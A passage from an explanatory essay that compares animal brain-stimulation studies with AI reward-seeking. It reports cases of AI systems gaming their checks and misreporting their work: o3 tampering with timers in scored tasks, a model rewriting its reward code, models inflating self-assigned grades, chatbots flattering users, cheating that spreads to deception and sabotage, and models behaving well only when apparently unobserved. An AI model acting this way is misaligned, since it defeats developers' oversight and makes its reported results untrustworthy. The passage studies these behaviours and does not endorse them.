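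Language models also cheat on tasks with automatic scoring. In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of research tasks and in under 1 percent on a larger set of software tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timer. One difference was that the model could see exactly how its work on the research tasks would be scored.

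Tampering with the reward has been rarer. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat on, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls results like this weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. It compares the reward process to a trainer handing fish to a bear for doing tricks. A bear strong enough to take the fish has no need to do the tricks, which suggests why weak forms of tampering might not stay weak.

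Metoyer summarizes two other studies of language models. In one, models that graded their own work inflated the grades when those grades determined their reward. In the other, reinforcement learning locked models into strategies that brought reward early, before they had discovered safer ones.

None of this shows that the models want reward, because a model that writes the expected answer into a program to pass a faulty test may just have learned a trick that worked. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this distinction, but says that some current models show signs of motives resembling a desire for reward. It proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

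This test would be the closest equivalent to giving a language model Olds's lever. But a model that suspected a trick might leave its reward alone, and training it to pass the test might only make it more suspicious.

Another weakness of all these cases as evidence about brain-like AGI is that language models first learn by imitating human writing, which is full of flattery, excuses and cheating. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that large models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them even before any training with rewards, so the models must have copied that flattery. The GPT-4o case is better evidence of what reward does, because flattery increased after the reward changed. But the reward may only have strengthened something the model had already picked up from people.

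Imitation also affects what a model learns from rewards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases. The model seems to have drawn on what human writing associates with cheaters. A learner that had never read human writing would not have that association.

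### What has an artificial counterpart

| Finding in animals or people | Closest artificial result | Type of learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rats give up food for brain stimulation | Agents with a reset button fail to solve the maze | Model-free |
| Most mice stop choosing stimulation that brings shocks | A charge for each press restores the task | Model-free |
| A pig keeps rooting its coins along the ground | Agents keep picking up and dropping the key | Model-free |
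| One cue blocks learning about another | A valued color or shape blocks a new one | Model-free |
| Sweeteners exploit an evolved reward | A new button defeats drives chosen by a search | Model-free |
| Rats rush to a salt lever they used to avoid | Dreamer 4 behaves differently when given another task | Model-based, partly imitation |
| People flatter those who judge them | Chatbots flatter their users | Language model |

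Dreamer 4 is only loosely comparable to the rats in the salt experiment. It takes its current task as an input, and changing the task immediately changes the rewards it predicts and the actions it chooses. But it had practiced each of its 20 tasks with a reward, whereas the rats had never been short of salt before.

The shock-rod experiment and Redish's idea that a drug's value could keep rising with use have no good artificial counterparts yet. Game agents don't model themselves, so none is comparable to a person who avoids cigarettes to keep from becoming someone who wants them. No one has built an agent with Approval Reward either, so human honesty in private has no artificial comparison. Some language models behave well when they seem to be unobserved, but they may have copied this too.

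Some of the gaps look easy to fill. Researchers could put Metoyer's reset button in a maze for a Dreamer agent that learns without imitation. If the animal evidence is a good guide, the agent should show no preference for the button until it presses it by chance. It should then quickly learn to seek it out, because it could simulate that press many times with its world model. But if the world model is good enough, the agent might also learn that pressing the button once and then going to the goal earns more than pressing it over and over, which Metoyer's agents did not learn.
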